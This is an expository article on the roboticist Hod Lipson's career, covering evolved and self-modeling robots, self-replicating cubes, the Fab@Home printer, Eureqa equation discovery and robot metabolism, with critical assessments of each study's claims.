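# Hod Lipson: career, work and public views of a roboticist

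## Who is Hod Lipson, and how did he come to robotics?

Hod Lipson, born in Haifa in 1967, is a mechanical engineer and roboticist who directs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University. He and his students build robots that a computer designs by simulated evolution, robots that assemble copies of themselves, and robots that learn a model of their own bodies. He came to robotics from computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts, already wondering how much of a design a computer could work out alone.

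Lipson earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 1989 at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. He then worked as a software developer and served five years in the Israeli Navy, according to *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2019). In 1994 he co-founded his first company, Tri-logical Technologies. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Tri-Logical Technologies LTD* lists it as a maker of tracking and communication devices for aviation, railways and defense, with 29 employees. Lipson then returned to the Technion for a doctorate under Moshe Shpitalni, a specialist in CAD and the manufacture of sheet-metal parts. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* dates the doctorate to 1998, while Columbia Engineering's staff profile, *Hod Lipson*, gives 1999. The 1998 date is more reliable because it comes from the university that awarded the degree, whereas the profile was written many years later.

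### A doctorate on reading sketches

Engineers tend to start a design with pencil and paper and turn to the computer only after making the main decisions. In *Conceptual design and analysis by sketching* (2000), Lipson and Shpitalni complained that most CAD systems were therefore little more than "passive three-dimensional drawing boards". They wanted software that could give feedback on a design while it was still a sketch. To do that, the software must first identify the object the sketch depicts.

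Lipson's doctoral problem was to get a program to reconstruct the three-dimensional object a person would see in one rough freehand drawing, without asking the user anything. This is hard because a drawing shows where each corner of the object lies on the page (its x and y) but not its depth (its z). Moving any corner toward or away from the viewer along the line of sight leaves the drawing unchanged, so infinitely many objects fit a single sketch. People nevertheless agree at once on which object they are looking at.

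Earlier programs mostly labeled each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or the border of a face that hides something behind it, and then looked for a consistent set of labels. One missing line could make the whole drawing impossible to solve. *Optimization-Based Reconstruction of a 3D Object From a Single Freehand Line Drawing*, which Lipson and Shpitalni published in 1996, instead uses rules of thumb about how drawings relate to solid things. For instance, lines that are parallel on paper are probably parallel in space, because lines that aren't parallel look parallel from only a few viewpoints. They listed twelve such rules, including that faces are flat and that corners are square if they could be.

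Each regularity became a penalty. Take two lines that meet at an angle θ′ on the page and at an angle θ in some proposed three-dimensional object. The penalty for breaking parallelism is w × θ², where the weight w depends on how parallel the lines are in the drawing:

w = max(0, 1.1 × exp(−(θ′/7°)²) − 0.1)

Lines exactly parallel on paper get a weight of 1. The weight drops to about 0.3 when they are 7 degrees apart and to zero beyond roughly 11 degrees, where the rule no longer applies to that pair. The decrease is gradual because hand-drawn lines are never quite parallel, and with a sharp cutoff a tiny wobble of the pencil could change the answer. The program adds up all the penalties, using a further coefficient to balance the twelve types against one another, and searches for the set of depths that minimizes the total. One of the n corners is fixed at depth zero, so the program searches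 over n − 1 numbers.

Lipson and Shpitalni tried three ways of searching. The one they preferred adjusted one corner at a time, over and over, until no change improved the result. Another changed many depths at once and usually took a third of the time, but sometimes never settled on an answer. The third was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many complete guesses at the object, varies them at random and repeats. It was the least likely of the three to get stuck on a mediocre answer, but it was slow because it needed a very large number of rounds.

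The results were good for the time. On a graphics workstation of the period, sketches with 10 to 70 corners took between 12 seconds and 28 minutes to process. A curved shell came out correctly even with a line missing from the drawing. But the models were somewhat distorted, and curved faces caused many more errors. The search could also end on a jumble of lines that matched the sketch only from one viewpoint, and the user then had to redraw it.

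Once the program has a solid object, it can start doing an engineer's work on it, which makes sketch reading a problem of automated design. In the 2000 paper, Lipson and Shpitalni used sheet-metal parts as an example. From a rough sketch, their system estimated the part's weight and number of bends, and worked out how to cut the part from a flat sheet. It started with all the faces as separate pieces and joined them one bend at a time. It applied a penalty for each bend and a much larger one for each piece left separate, and it rejected any layout in which pieces overlapped. It then drew the result on the user's sketch in deliberately wobbly strokes, so that users wouldn't take the estimates for exact measurements.

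The person still supplied the idea, and the computer interpreted the design and worked out its consequences. In Lipson's next project, the computer started without a human design.

### Evolved robots at Brandeis

In 1998 Lipson became a postdoctoral researcher at Brandeis University, near Boston, with the computer scientist Jordan Pollack. Pollack's group had already used evolutionary algorithms to design objects that people could build. Brandeis University's *Evolutionary Lego Crane* shows a crane whose arm was designed this way and could lift half a kilogram. The computer printed a diagram of the arm, and a person assembled the bricks.

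Lipson and Pollack wanted to remove that person, partly for economic reasons. Teams of engineers design robots at great expense, so only products that sell in large numbers, such as toys, can repay the cost. If a computer could both design a robot and have it made, a one-off machine might become affordable. Their other reason came from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, published in *Nature* on August 31, 2000, they argued that artificial creatures could sustain their own evolution only if design and manufacture became as automatic as movement already was.

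Lipson and Pollack made the bodies by 3D printing, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. A printer needs no molds or special tools for a new shape, so it suits a process that produces odd, one-off bodies. Other researchers had evolved creatures that existed only in simulation, or evolved control programs for robots whose bodies people had designed. To Lipson and Pollack's knowledge, nobody had connected artificial evolution to an automatic construction process before.

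A robot could contain bars, which connected at ball joints, and artificial neurons, small units that added up signals from other neurons and switched on past a threshold. If a neuron was connected to a bar, the bar became an actuator, lengthening and shortening as the neuron's output changed. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but could not react to their surroundings. Lipson and Pollack chose such elementary parts because the more an engineer builds into the parts, the more of the final design is the engineer's.

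Evolution started from 200 empty robots, with no bars and no neurons. The program then repeated one short cycle:

- It picked a robot, with better scorers more likely to be picked, and copied it with at least one random change. The commonest change was a small adjustment to the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection. Rarer ones split a bar in two, wired a neuron to a bar, or added or removed a loose part.
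- It simulated the copy and measured its fitness, which was the net distance that the robot's center of mass moved over 12 cycles of its neural network.
- It put the copy into the population in place of a robot chosen at random.

A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated robots. For the first several tens of generations nothing moved, because movement needs a network with a changing output and a connection from that network to a bar, and both had to arise by chance. The winning robots had around 20 building blocks. Some were symmetrical, although nothing in the program required symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggested that a symmetrical machine is more likely to travel in a straight line and so cover more net distance.

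A simulator always leaves something out, and a design can depend on what is missing. The reality gap is the resulting loss of performance when a design or behavior that worked in simulation is tried on a physical robot. To guard against it, Lipson and Pollack added random noise to the simulation and simulated only slow movement, in which the robot would be stable if it froze at any instant. This allows crawling but rules out jumping.

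They then built three of the winners. A program turned each stick figure into a solid body, and a commercial 3D printer printed it in thermoplastic, with every ball already inside its socket. Thin supports held the moving parts in place during printing and snapped off when the robot first moved. People pushed standard motors into the body, and a small computer ran the evolved neural network.

| Machine | How it moves | Print time | Distance in simulation | Distance in reality, corrected for size | Distance as measured |
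|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | pushes a central bar against the floor, like a hinge | 22 hours | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 35 cm |
| Arrow | two side limbs push while the middle pulls in, then the reverse | 12 hours | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 18 cm |
| Pusher | pushes an actuator down onto the floor from a raised body | 18 hours | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 15 cm |

The size correction accounts for the printed robots being smaller than the simulated ones. With it, the tetrahedron's distance matched its simulation to within a millimeter, but the arrow traveled only 38 percent of its predicted distance and the pusher a little over a quarter. The robot that traveled the least in simulation went the farthest on a real floor. Lipson and Pollack wrote that the machines "faithfully reproduced their virtual ancestors' behaviour". That seems fair as a description of how the robots moved, since each crawled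 the way its simulation had shown, but it is too generous about how far they went.

Lipson and Pollack blamed slipping limbs, which meant that their model of friction was unrealistic. A search that rewards distance will also reward any simulator error that increases it, so the highest simulated scores may be the least trustworthy. Three machines are far too few to establish this, but their results fit the pattern.

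By Lipson and Pollack's own account, people only snapped in the motors and told the simulation what kind of parts and physics it had to work with. That second task was substantial, since people had designed the generic bar, joint and motor mount that the conversion program used, and had chosen distance as the measure of success. Calling the whole system "a primitive replicating robot" is also a stretch, because it could not make its own motors, electronics or printer. It did, however, produce working bodies and controllers that no engineer had designed.

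Outside reactions varied. The computer scientist Worthy Martin told The Cavalier Daily (2000), the University of Virginia's student newspaper, that the machines were "very old technology". The novelty of the crawling plastic trusses lay in how they came about, though Martin's description of the machines themselves is hard to dispute. Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told HPCwire (2000) that one might someday send building blocks into space and let them evolve there. A comment by the roboticist Rodney Brooks a few months later suggests caution about the word "lifeforms" in the title. Brooks (2001) wrote in *The relationship between matter and life* that neither artificial intelligence nor artificial life had produced anything that could pass for a living organism "for more than an instant".

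Sam Kriegman used the same recipe in a later doctoral thesis. He evolved designs in simulation and had some of them made from hundreds of soft silicone blocks and others from living frog cells. Lipson and Pollack had also identified a step missing from their own project, feeding the real machine's performance back into the evolution. Lipson took up that idea at Cornell University, where in 2006 his group presented a robot that learned a model of its own body.

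### The years at MIT

Lipson also worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during this period. Columbia Engineering lists a postdoctoral post in mechanical engineering there, but the author note in Lipson and Shpitalni's 2000 paper describes him as a "lecturer and visiting scholar" at MIT and a postdoctoral associate at Brandeis. The note is more accurate because it dates from the time. So he taught mechanical engineering at MIT while evolving robots in the computer science department at Brandeis.

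Lipson's MIT connection also led to research. The evolved robots had no obvious way to grow much more complicated, and the *Nature* paper had named the self-organization of complex modular structures as a main subject for future work. A module is a part that works more or less separately from the rest, as a wheel or an eye does. Engineers like modules because they can change one without upsetting the others. In *On the Origin of Modular Variation* (2002), Lipson, Pollack and Nam Suh, an MIT professor of mechanical engineering, studied how modules could evolve without anyone specifying them. In simple computer simulations, modularity appeared by itself when the requirements for a design kept changing, and the degree of separation rose with the logarithm of the rate of change. The practical advice for engineers was to keep changing the requirements if they want an evolutionary algorithm to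 produce modular designs.

Gardner and Zuidema challenged this result in *Is evolvability involved in the origin of modular variation?* They admired the mathematics but showed that selection acted directly on the quantity that Lipson and colleagues had used as a sign of modularity, so a rise in it was not reliable evidence that evolution had favored modularity itself. By then Lipson had left both Boston-area posts for Cornell, where he joined the faculty in 2001.

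## What did his laboratory at Cornell build, and with whom?

Lipson founded the Computational Synthesis Laboratory at Cornell in July 2001 and ran it there for 14 years. He and his students built a robot that worked out the shape of its own body, a stack of cubes that assembled a second stack, a 3D printer for hobbyists, and a program that found equations in experimental data. The group became the Creative Machines Lab in 2010 and moved to Columbia in the summer of 2015, according to the lab history on LittleSis, a database of people and organizations.

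Lipson used "synthesis" to mean combining parts into a machine that does a given job. On a web page from his Cornell years, he asked readers to imagine a Lego set with motors, sensors and logic as well as bricks. The builder knows how each piece behaves and which pieces fit together, but still has to find a combination that does a job, such as moving itself. Lipson wrote that engineers do this all the time but had no formal model of how to do it automatically. The evolved robots of 2000 were one attempt to automate it, though the reality gap had limited two of them.

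### A robot that learned its own body

One way to reduce a simulator's errors is to correct it with results from the real machine. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson did this with a four-legged robot, described in *Science* in November 2006. The robot learned a self-model, an internal simulation of its own body that predicts what its movements will do.

Engineers usually write such a model by hand, and it stops being accurate if a leg breaks. A robot with no model can still recover by trying movements until something works, but this takes hundreds or thousands of physical trials. Bongard told Scientific American that so many trials would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

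The robot had eight motorized joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. Its software started with no information about how the parts of the body were connected. It considered any flat arrangement of eight limb parts, including a single chain or a branching tree, and went through a repeating cycle:

1. The robot made a movement, at first a random one, and recorded how its body tilted.
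2. The software built 15 rival models of the body and adjusted them to reproduce the tilts recorded so far.
3. It tried out possible movements on all the models and picked the one on which their predictions disagreed most.
4. The robot performed that movement, and the software used the new reading to improve the models.

The third step is the important one, because a movement does little to separate good models from bad ones if they all predict the same tilt. When one model predicts a tilt to the left and another a tilt to the right, at least one of them must be wrong, and a single movement will show which.

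After 16 movements, the software used the most accurate model to search for a sequence of motor commands that moved the simulated body forward. The real robot, which had not practiced walking, then carried out that sequence.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson tested whether choosing the movements helped by comparing the method with two that used random movements. Each method had 30 runs of 16 movements and used about the same amount of computing. They repeated the comparison after the robot had lost the lower part of one leg, which left that leg 9.7 cm long. This time the software kept the body plan it had already found and only re-estimated the sizes of the limbs.

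| How the robot gathered data | Runs that found the correct body plan | Average model error before damage | Average error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random movements, then modeling | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random movements alternating with modeling | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Movements chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference in the number of correct body plans could be luck, since 30 runs is a small sample. The errors in centimeters are better evidence. After the damage, the chosen movements cut the average error by more than half, and the results varied much less from run to run.

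Even the best method found the wrong body plan more often than the right one, and a robot cannot check its model from the outside. As a partial substitute, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used agreement between models. Runs whose models disagreed less also tended to have more accurate models (a rank correlation of 0.425), so they took the run with the most agreement and used its best model to plan 30 gaits. On the physical robot, these gaits showed a clear forward trend, unlike 30 random behaviors. The distances did not match the predictions exactly, probably because of friction and because the robot could tip either way from some symmetrical postures. With the damaged leg, the robot learned a new model, planned a different gait and moved forward again.

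Each run took 16 movements, but the model behind the gaits was the best of 30 runs, which took 480 movements in total. A rover limited to one run would have had slightly less than an even chance of getting its own body plan right. People had also supplied the simulated physics and the list of possible bodies. Still, the robot recovered from an injury without a recovery plan prepared in advance, and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns told Peter Weiss of *Science News* that the work offered "a new way toward solving this important problem".

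Zykov was a graduate student in mechanical engineering. Bongard had become a computer scientist at the University of Vermont by the time the paper appeared. In 2007 Bongard and Lipson published a method for working out the equations of a changing system from its behavior, which led toward the lab's later work on scientific data. Lipson's group returned to self-models at Columbia.

### Cubes that copied themselves

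Zykov had already worked on another machine with a lifelike ability, copying itself. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson, 2005) presented a modular robot, meaning one assembled from many similar units that can be detached and rearranged. The units, which the group called "molecubes", were cubes about four inches (10 cm) on a side. Each had a motor, a microprocessor with the complete copying program, and electromagnets on its faces for gripping and releasing other cubes. The two halves of a cube swiveled against each other along a diagonal cut, so a straight stack could bend over.

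Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how a stack of four robotic cubes built a copy of itself. The stack bent down and set its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then picked up new cubes from "feeding stations" and added them to the first. A stack can't reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helped by changing its posture. Copying took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. People kept the feeding stations filled, and the cubes drew their power from the table.

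Gregory Chirikjian of Johns Hopkins University told Weiss that the robot put complex parts together in a trivial way, and that it would be more impressive to start with simple parts and end with something complex. Moshe Sipper of Ben-Gurion University saw the same limitation but thought the approach opened up "nice avenues". Jordan Pollack, Lipson's former supervisor at Brandeis, called the work a "tour de force of elegant engineering".

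Chirikjian's description is accurate. People put the cubes on the table, and nearly everything difficult about the second robot was already inside them. Lipson answered that self-replication comes in degrees and depends on the surroundings. In 2003, he and Bryant Adams, a graduate student in mathematics, had worked out a way to measure it. A rabbit, in one of their examples, replicates well in a forest, poorly in a desert and even worse in deep space. By that standard the cubes did replicate, but only in an environment that supplied them with more ready-made cubes.

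The work had more practical use for repair than for reproduction. Lipson suggested that a robot on Mars could carry spare modules and swap out broken ones. Efstathios Mytilinaios, a computer science student on the project, had left for Microsoft by the time the paper came out. He also worked with Zykov, Lipson and Mark Desnoyer on a later study, in which they both evolved self-reproducing machines and designed them by hand. Lipson's Columbia group returned to the larger idea in its work on robot metabolism.

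### A 3D printer to build at home

The crawling robots of 2000 depended on a commercial 3D printer. Techgage's *Rapid prototyping at home* reported that Lipson told New Scientist such machines cost between $20,000 and $1.5 million in 2006. Evan Malone, a doctoral student in the lab, designed a cheaper one called Fab@Home, and he and Lipson released its plans and software for anyone to use and change.

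In *Fab@Home*, Malone and Lipson (2006) blamed the high price of 3D printers on a vicious cycle. Few people bought printers because they had few uses, and the low demand kept prices high and new uses rare. The same had been true of computers until the Altair 8800, a $400 kit from the 1970s that let hobbyists own a computer and find uses for it. Lipson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) that commercial printers were "not hackable" and were holding back their own progress.

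Fab@Home was about the size of a microwave oven. Two motors moved a syringe back and forth and from side to side, a third raised and lowered the surface underneath, and a fourth pressed the plunger. Malone and Lipson chose a syringe because it can deposit many kinds of material and is easy to understand. The parts cost $2,037, not counting shipping or laser cutting for the acrylic frame. Assembly took about 12 hours and required some soldering. Malone and Lipson put reliability and looks ahead of the lowest price because they feared that a kit that kept breaking would put hobbyists off. Even so, the boards that powered the motors caused problems, and they had to replace some of the components.

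The first machine went to a public workshop in Pretoria, South Africa, in June 2006, and another went to a biology laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York. Malone and Lipson acknowledged in a 2007 article that a similar British project, RepRap, came before Fab@Home. RepRap aimed to make a printer that could produce most of its own parts, while Fab@Home aimed to get printers to more people. Malone and Lipson also took the variety of uses people asked about as a sign that the open approach might well succeed. Those questions are evidence of curiosity more than of success, because the two had predicted that users would improve the machine.

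In October 2008, Malone posted a draft plan at NextFab for a "FutureFab" system meant to combine printed objects with electronic components, according to EduTechWiki's *Fab lab*. Lipson was also interested in printing living tissue, and Columbia Engineering lists him as a co-founder of the bioprinting company 3DBio in 2014.

### Eureqa and the double pendulum

The self-modeling robot had searched for a simulation that explained its sensor readings. Michael Schmidt, a doctoral student in computational biology, worked with Lipson on a program that searched for equations instead. They used symbolic regression, which looks for a readable equation that fits the data. It has to find the form of the equation as well as its numbers, whereas ordinary regression starts with a chosen form, such as a straight line, and finds the best slope.

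The search is an evolutionary algorithm that starts with random combinations of constants, measured quantities, arithmetic operations and functions such as sine and cosine. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) wanted it to find conservation laws, which are equations for a quantity, such as total energy, that stays constant while a system moves.

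The trouble is that many worthless expressions stay constant too. For instance, sin²(x) + cos²(x) equals 1 whatever x is, so it carries no information about the system. Schmidt and Lipson therefore asked a candidate equation to predict how one measured quantity changes with another. Suppose some expression f(x, y) stays constant as x and y change. Any effect of x on f must then be canceled by the effect of y, which fixes the slope:

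dy/dx = −(∂f/∂x) / (∂f/∂y)

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. If x² + y² is constant, for example, the slope must be −x/y, and the program can compare this with the slope in the data. The worthless expression fails this test because both its rates of change are zero, so it predicts no slope.

Schmidt and Lipson tried the method on apparatus from undergraduate physics courses, including sliding masses on springs and a pendulum. The hardest case was a double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion can become chaotic. A camera tracked the arms, and the program received their angles and speeds. The program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores to find the equation for the pendulum's energy. When they started the search with pieces of the equations for simpler systems, the time fell to 7 or 8 hours.

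People influenced the result through the data they gave the program and the equation they chose from its output. Given only positions, the program found that a single pendulum moves in a circle, and it needed speeds to find energy laws. Given only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is only approximately true there because gravity still has some effect. The program produced about ten equations of different lengths, and a person chose among them. In every experiment, the exact law was the equation at which accuracy jumped the most for a small increase in length.

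Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had worked without any prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer disputed this almost at once, in a first critique in 2009. *Science* rejected the technical comment they submitted. They posted a version in 2012, *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, with two main objections.

One was that the published formula could not have worked. They proved that, for systems with more than two variables, it gives every possible equation the same perfect score. They concluded that Schmidt and Lipson had probably used a different formula.

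The other concerned what that different formula assumed. For a position x, its speed v and its acceleration a, Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction rewards an equation f if

v × ∂f/∂x + a × ∂f/∂v = 0

This condition follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard way of writing the laws of motion in terms of energy. In their view, the program found energy laws because its scoring rule already contained them. Changing a plus sign to a minus turns the rule into a form of Newton's second law for some systems.

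The objection is stronger for complicated systems than for simple ones. With a single moving mass, the condition requires only that f stay constant over time, which anyone looking for a conserved quantity has to assume. With several moving parts, such as the double pendulum's two, applying the condition to one position and speed at a time assumes more. So "without any prior knowledge" was too strong, although the program still had to find the equation among a vast number of candidates. Schmidt wrote a rebuttal in 2009, but Hillar and Sommer still held in 2012 that the claim appeared to be false.

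The method was still popular. Bongard praised it in Communications of the ACM for assuming very little about the form of an equation, though he was not a neutral judge, having co-authored related work with Lipson. The software, named Eureqa, came out in November 2009. Cornell Alumni Magazine reports that Lipson offered it free online and received many requests from researchers. Schmidt finished his thesis, *Machine Science*, in 2011, the year Lipson co-founded Nutonian to develop Eureqa commercially. DataRobot now owns the program, according to Wikipedia's article *Eureqa*. In 2017, Schmidt co-authored a paper on testing automated modeling for industry.

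A review, *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), credits the 2009 work with starting a new field. That is generous, since Hillar and Sommer pointed to a 1987 paper that had already extracted equations of motion from data. But researchers still work on the problem Schmidt and Lipson set. *Think like a Scientist* (2026), which cites them, uses a language-model agent to search for equations, with physics explicitly guiding the search.

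### Which parts of a neural network can be reused?

Near the end of Lipson's time at Cornell, his lab also studied deep neural networks, which process an image through a series of layers. Jason Yosinski, a Cornell computer science student, led the work with Jeff Clune, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Lipson. The Cornell Daily Sun's *The Scientist* (2012) described Clune's earlier work as a visiting scientist in Lipson's lab, where he evolved simulated robots. By 2014 Clune was at the University of Wyoming.

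The first layer of an image network usually learns to detect simple things such as edges and patches of color, whatever the pictures show. The last layer has to be specific to its task, because it names the objects. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured where the layers change from general to specific. They divided 1,000 kinds of object into two halves, with about 645,000 pictures in each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the pictures.

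The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Performance fell when they copied more, and a control experiment showed two causes. In the control, they copied a network's lower layers into a new network and trained it on the same pictures. Performance still fell when they copied only up to a middle layer, because neighboring layers had learned to depend on each other and the new upper layers could not relearn the arrangement. This caused most of the loss at layers three to five, while features too specific to the original pictures caused most of it at layers six and seven.

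The most useful result came when they let the copied layers continue learning. The new networks outperformed ones trained only on the second set of pictures by 1.6 percent on average, and by 2.1 percent when at least five layers were copied. Control networks trained for just as long did not improve as much, so extra training time did not explain the gain. Engineers had mainly reused trained layers when they had too few pictures to train a network from scratch, and this result gave them a reason to do it even when they had plenty.

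## What has he worked on at Columbia, and what is his role now?

Lipson moved the Creative Machines Lab from Cornell to Columbia University in the summer of 2015, and he still directs it. As of November 2026, Columbia Engineering also lists him as the James and Sally Scapa Professor of Innovation, chair of the Department of Mechanical Engineering and co-director of the school's Maker Space. Much of the lab's research at Columbia continues two projects from Cornell, the four-legged robot that learned a model of its own body and the cubes that copied themselves.

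### Self-models without a built-in simulator

The four-legged robot had relied on simulated physics and a list of possible bodies that people supplied. In 2019 Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski, a doctoral student in computer science, modeled a robot arm with four joints without using either. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that the arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. A deep neural network learned from these to predict where the arm's gripper would go. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the real arm to within about 4 centimeters.

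Kwiatkowski and Lipson used the model to make the arm pick up objects and drop them into a container. The arm succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps. When it carried out the whole sequence without feedback, it succeeded 44 percent of the time, probably because small errors added up. They then replaced one part with a deformed one. The arm detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

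Without built-in physics, the arm needed more data to learn. It had half as many joints as the four-legged robot, yet it recorded about 1,000 trajectories, while the older robot had inferred a self-model from 16 movements. A model of the gripper is also of limited use in a crowded space, because it can't predict whether the elbow will hit something.

Boyuan Chen, who later became an assistant professor at Duke University, led the work on a model of a robot's whole body. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed five depth cameras around and above a commercial robot arm. Depth cameras record distance as well as color. While the arm moved at random, a program merged the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface and stored it with the joint angles.

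The network learned to predict, from the robot's joint angles, how far a given point in space is from the robot's surface.

d = F(C(X), K(A))

X is the point, A is the set of joint angles and d is the distance, which is zero on the robot's surface. C and K are networks that process the point and the angles separately, and F combines their results. To touch a ball, the planning program looks for joint angles that bring d close to zero at the ball. To avoid a block, it rejects arm positions that bring d too close to zero on the block's surface. The program can calculate from the network which way to turn each joint, so it doesn't have to guess the angles.

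The model was accurate to about 1 percent of the arm's workspace. In simulation, Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks that involved reaching past a block. The planner found 95 paths that the self-model predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were.

The model could also diagnose a fault. When Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor, its joint stayed at 90 degrees whatever the command. The program searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape in the camera images, and it repeatedly put that joint at about 90 degrees, indicating a motor fault. When they attached a plastic stick to the gripper instead, the inferred angles all matched the commands, so the body itself must have changed. They then updated the model with fifty new readings and about eight minutes of retraining. The program only had to choose between these two kinds of change, which made the diagnosis easier.

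*Science Robotics* published the work in July 2022. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), the robot learned its model in about three hours "without any human assistance". But the 2021 preprint gives 7,888 readings of the real arm at about eight seconds each, or more than 17 hours in total. People also had to set up and calibrate the five cameras.

### One camera instead of five

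Yuhang Hu, a researcher in the lab, wanted a robot to learn its body from one ordinary camera, as a person might with a mirror. A flat picture has no depth, a problem Lipson had also faced in his doctoral work on sketches. To solve this, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used neural radiance fields, a computer vision technique that works out the three-dimensional shape of a scene from many pictures taken from different directions.

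Their camera stayed still, but the first two joints of the arm turned and tilted everything above them. This produces the same pictures as a camera moving around an arm with a fixed base. For each point in space, the network predicted a density σ, which is above zero where the robot's body is, and a visibility α, which is zero where the camera can't see the point. The program then drew a picture by adding up the points along each line of sight:

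pixel = σ₁α₁ + σ₂α₂ + … + σₘαₘ

Training adjusted the network until these pictures matched the arm's real silhouette. The visibility term mattered a lot. Two versions that instead used the standard rendering methods for radiance fields learned to produce only black images.

Hu and colleagues collected 12,000 small pictures, used 10,000 to develop the model and kept the rest for testing. The model took up 333 kilobytes, less than a third the size of Chen's. An arm using it followed a spiral through the air and found a path around obstacles whose positions it had been given. After the researchers replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one, they corrected the model by retraining it on new pictures. The method also worked on a second arm with a different arrangement of joints.

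*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2025. Hu and colleagues had no equipment to measure the arm's shape in three dimensions, so they measured accuracy by comparing predicted pictures with real ones. Their errors were lower than those from reusing the most similar training picture, but the errors can't be compared with the 1 percent that Chen reported. The claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of how the robot moves is a little too strong, because the formulas include how the first two joints rotate and only the rest has to come from the pictures. Hu and colleagues also painted the arms black and blue and filmed them against a plain background so that a program could separate robot from room by color.

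A working robot will often appear on camera with people or other robots, and it has to tell which body is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), a group in China and at Carnegie Mellon University unconnected with Lipson's lab, took up this problem in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, which cites the Columbia self-models. They trained a humanoid with 29 joints to find the body in view that matched its own joint angles. It chose correctly more than 99.5 percent of the time, even beside an identical robot in simulation. It then learned a self-model from images of that body and used the model to reach a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

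### Faces

Hu and Lipson also applied self-modeling to robot faces. Their robot head Emo made random expressions in front of a camera and learned which motor commands produced which expression. A second network, trained on videos of people, predicted a person's next expression from the first slight movements of their face. In *Science Robotics* in 2024, the group reported that Emo could anticipate a smile by about 0.8 seconds and smile along with the person. The timing matters because a robot that smiles only after the person has finished looks as if it is imitating them. The lab later trained a robot face to move its lips in time with speech.

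### Does a "self" form without being designed?

In all these projects, researchers set out to give the robot a self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), all of the Creative Machines Lab, looked for something similar in ordinary controllers that had no such component. Their paper, *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, defines the "self" as the part of a network that changes least while the robot learns different things.

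They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and repeated the cycle many times with the same network. They trained control networks on a single behavior for just as long. They then grouped artificial neurons that tended to be active together and checked which groups persisted when the behavior changed. In the networks that kept switching, the largest group was clearly more stable than the rest, by an average of 16.9 percentage points on their measure of persistence. This separation was much weaker in the control networks.

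Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tested whether the stable group of neurons was stable only because it did very little. When a network had to learn a new behavior, freezing this group did less harm than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, but damaging it did more harm, so the group was doing useful work. They found the same pattern of stability in a simulated six-legged robot and a simulated arm.

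It is less certain that this part represents the robot's body. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reasoned that "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself". But the three behaviors also shared a floor, gravity and a simulator, and the network could have reused what it had learned about any of these. A good test would be to change the body while keeping the behaviors the same. The researchers did not claim that the robots were conscious.

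### Robots that take in parts

Lipson has complained that robots' bodies have not kept up with their software. In Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, he called those bodies "monolithic, unadaptive, and unrecyclable". Philippe Wyder, a researcher at Columbia and the University of Washington, led the lab's attempt to change this. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) use the term "robot metabolism" for robots that grow or repair themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots. They require the robot to do the physical work itself, with help only from robots made of the same parts, and to receive nothing from outside except energy and robots or robot parts.

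Their part is the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimeters long that can stretch to 43. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so that links can join at almost any angle. A single link can only crawl forward and backward. The main experiment built up a more capable robot from seven of them:

1. Six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle joined the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
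3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded up into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

With the stick, the tetrahedron went 66.5 percent faster down a 10-degree slope. The figures for single steps show where the gain came from. Wyder and colleagues measured each shape's progress in body lengths per crawling cycle, both in simulation and on carpet:

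| Shape | Simulation | Real robot | Real as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.355 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Triangle | 0.338 | 0.057 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron | 0.327 | 0.267 | 82% |
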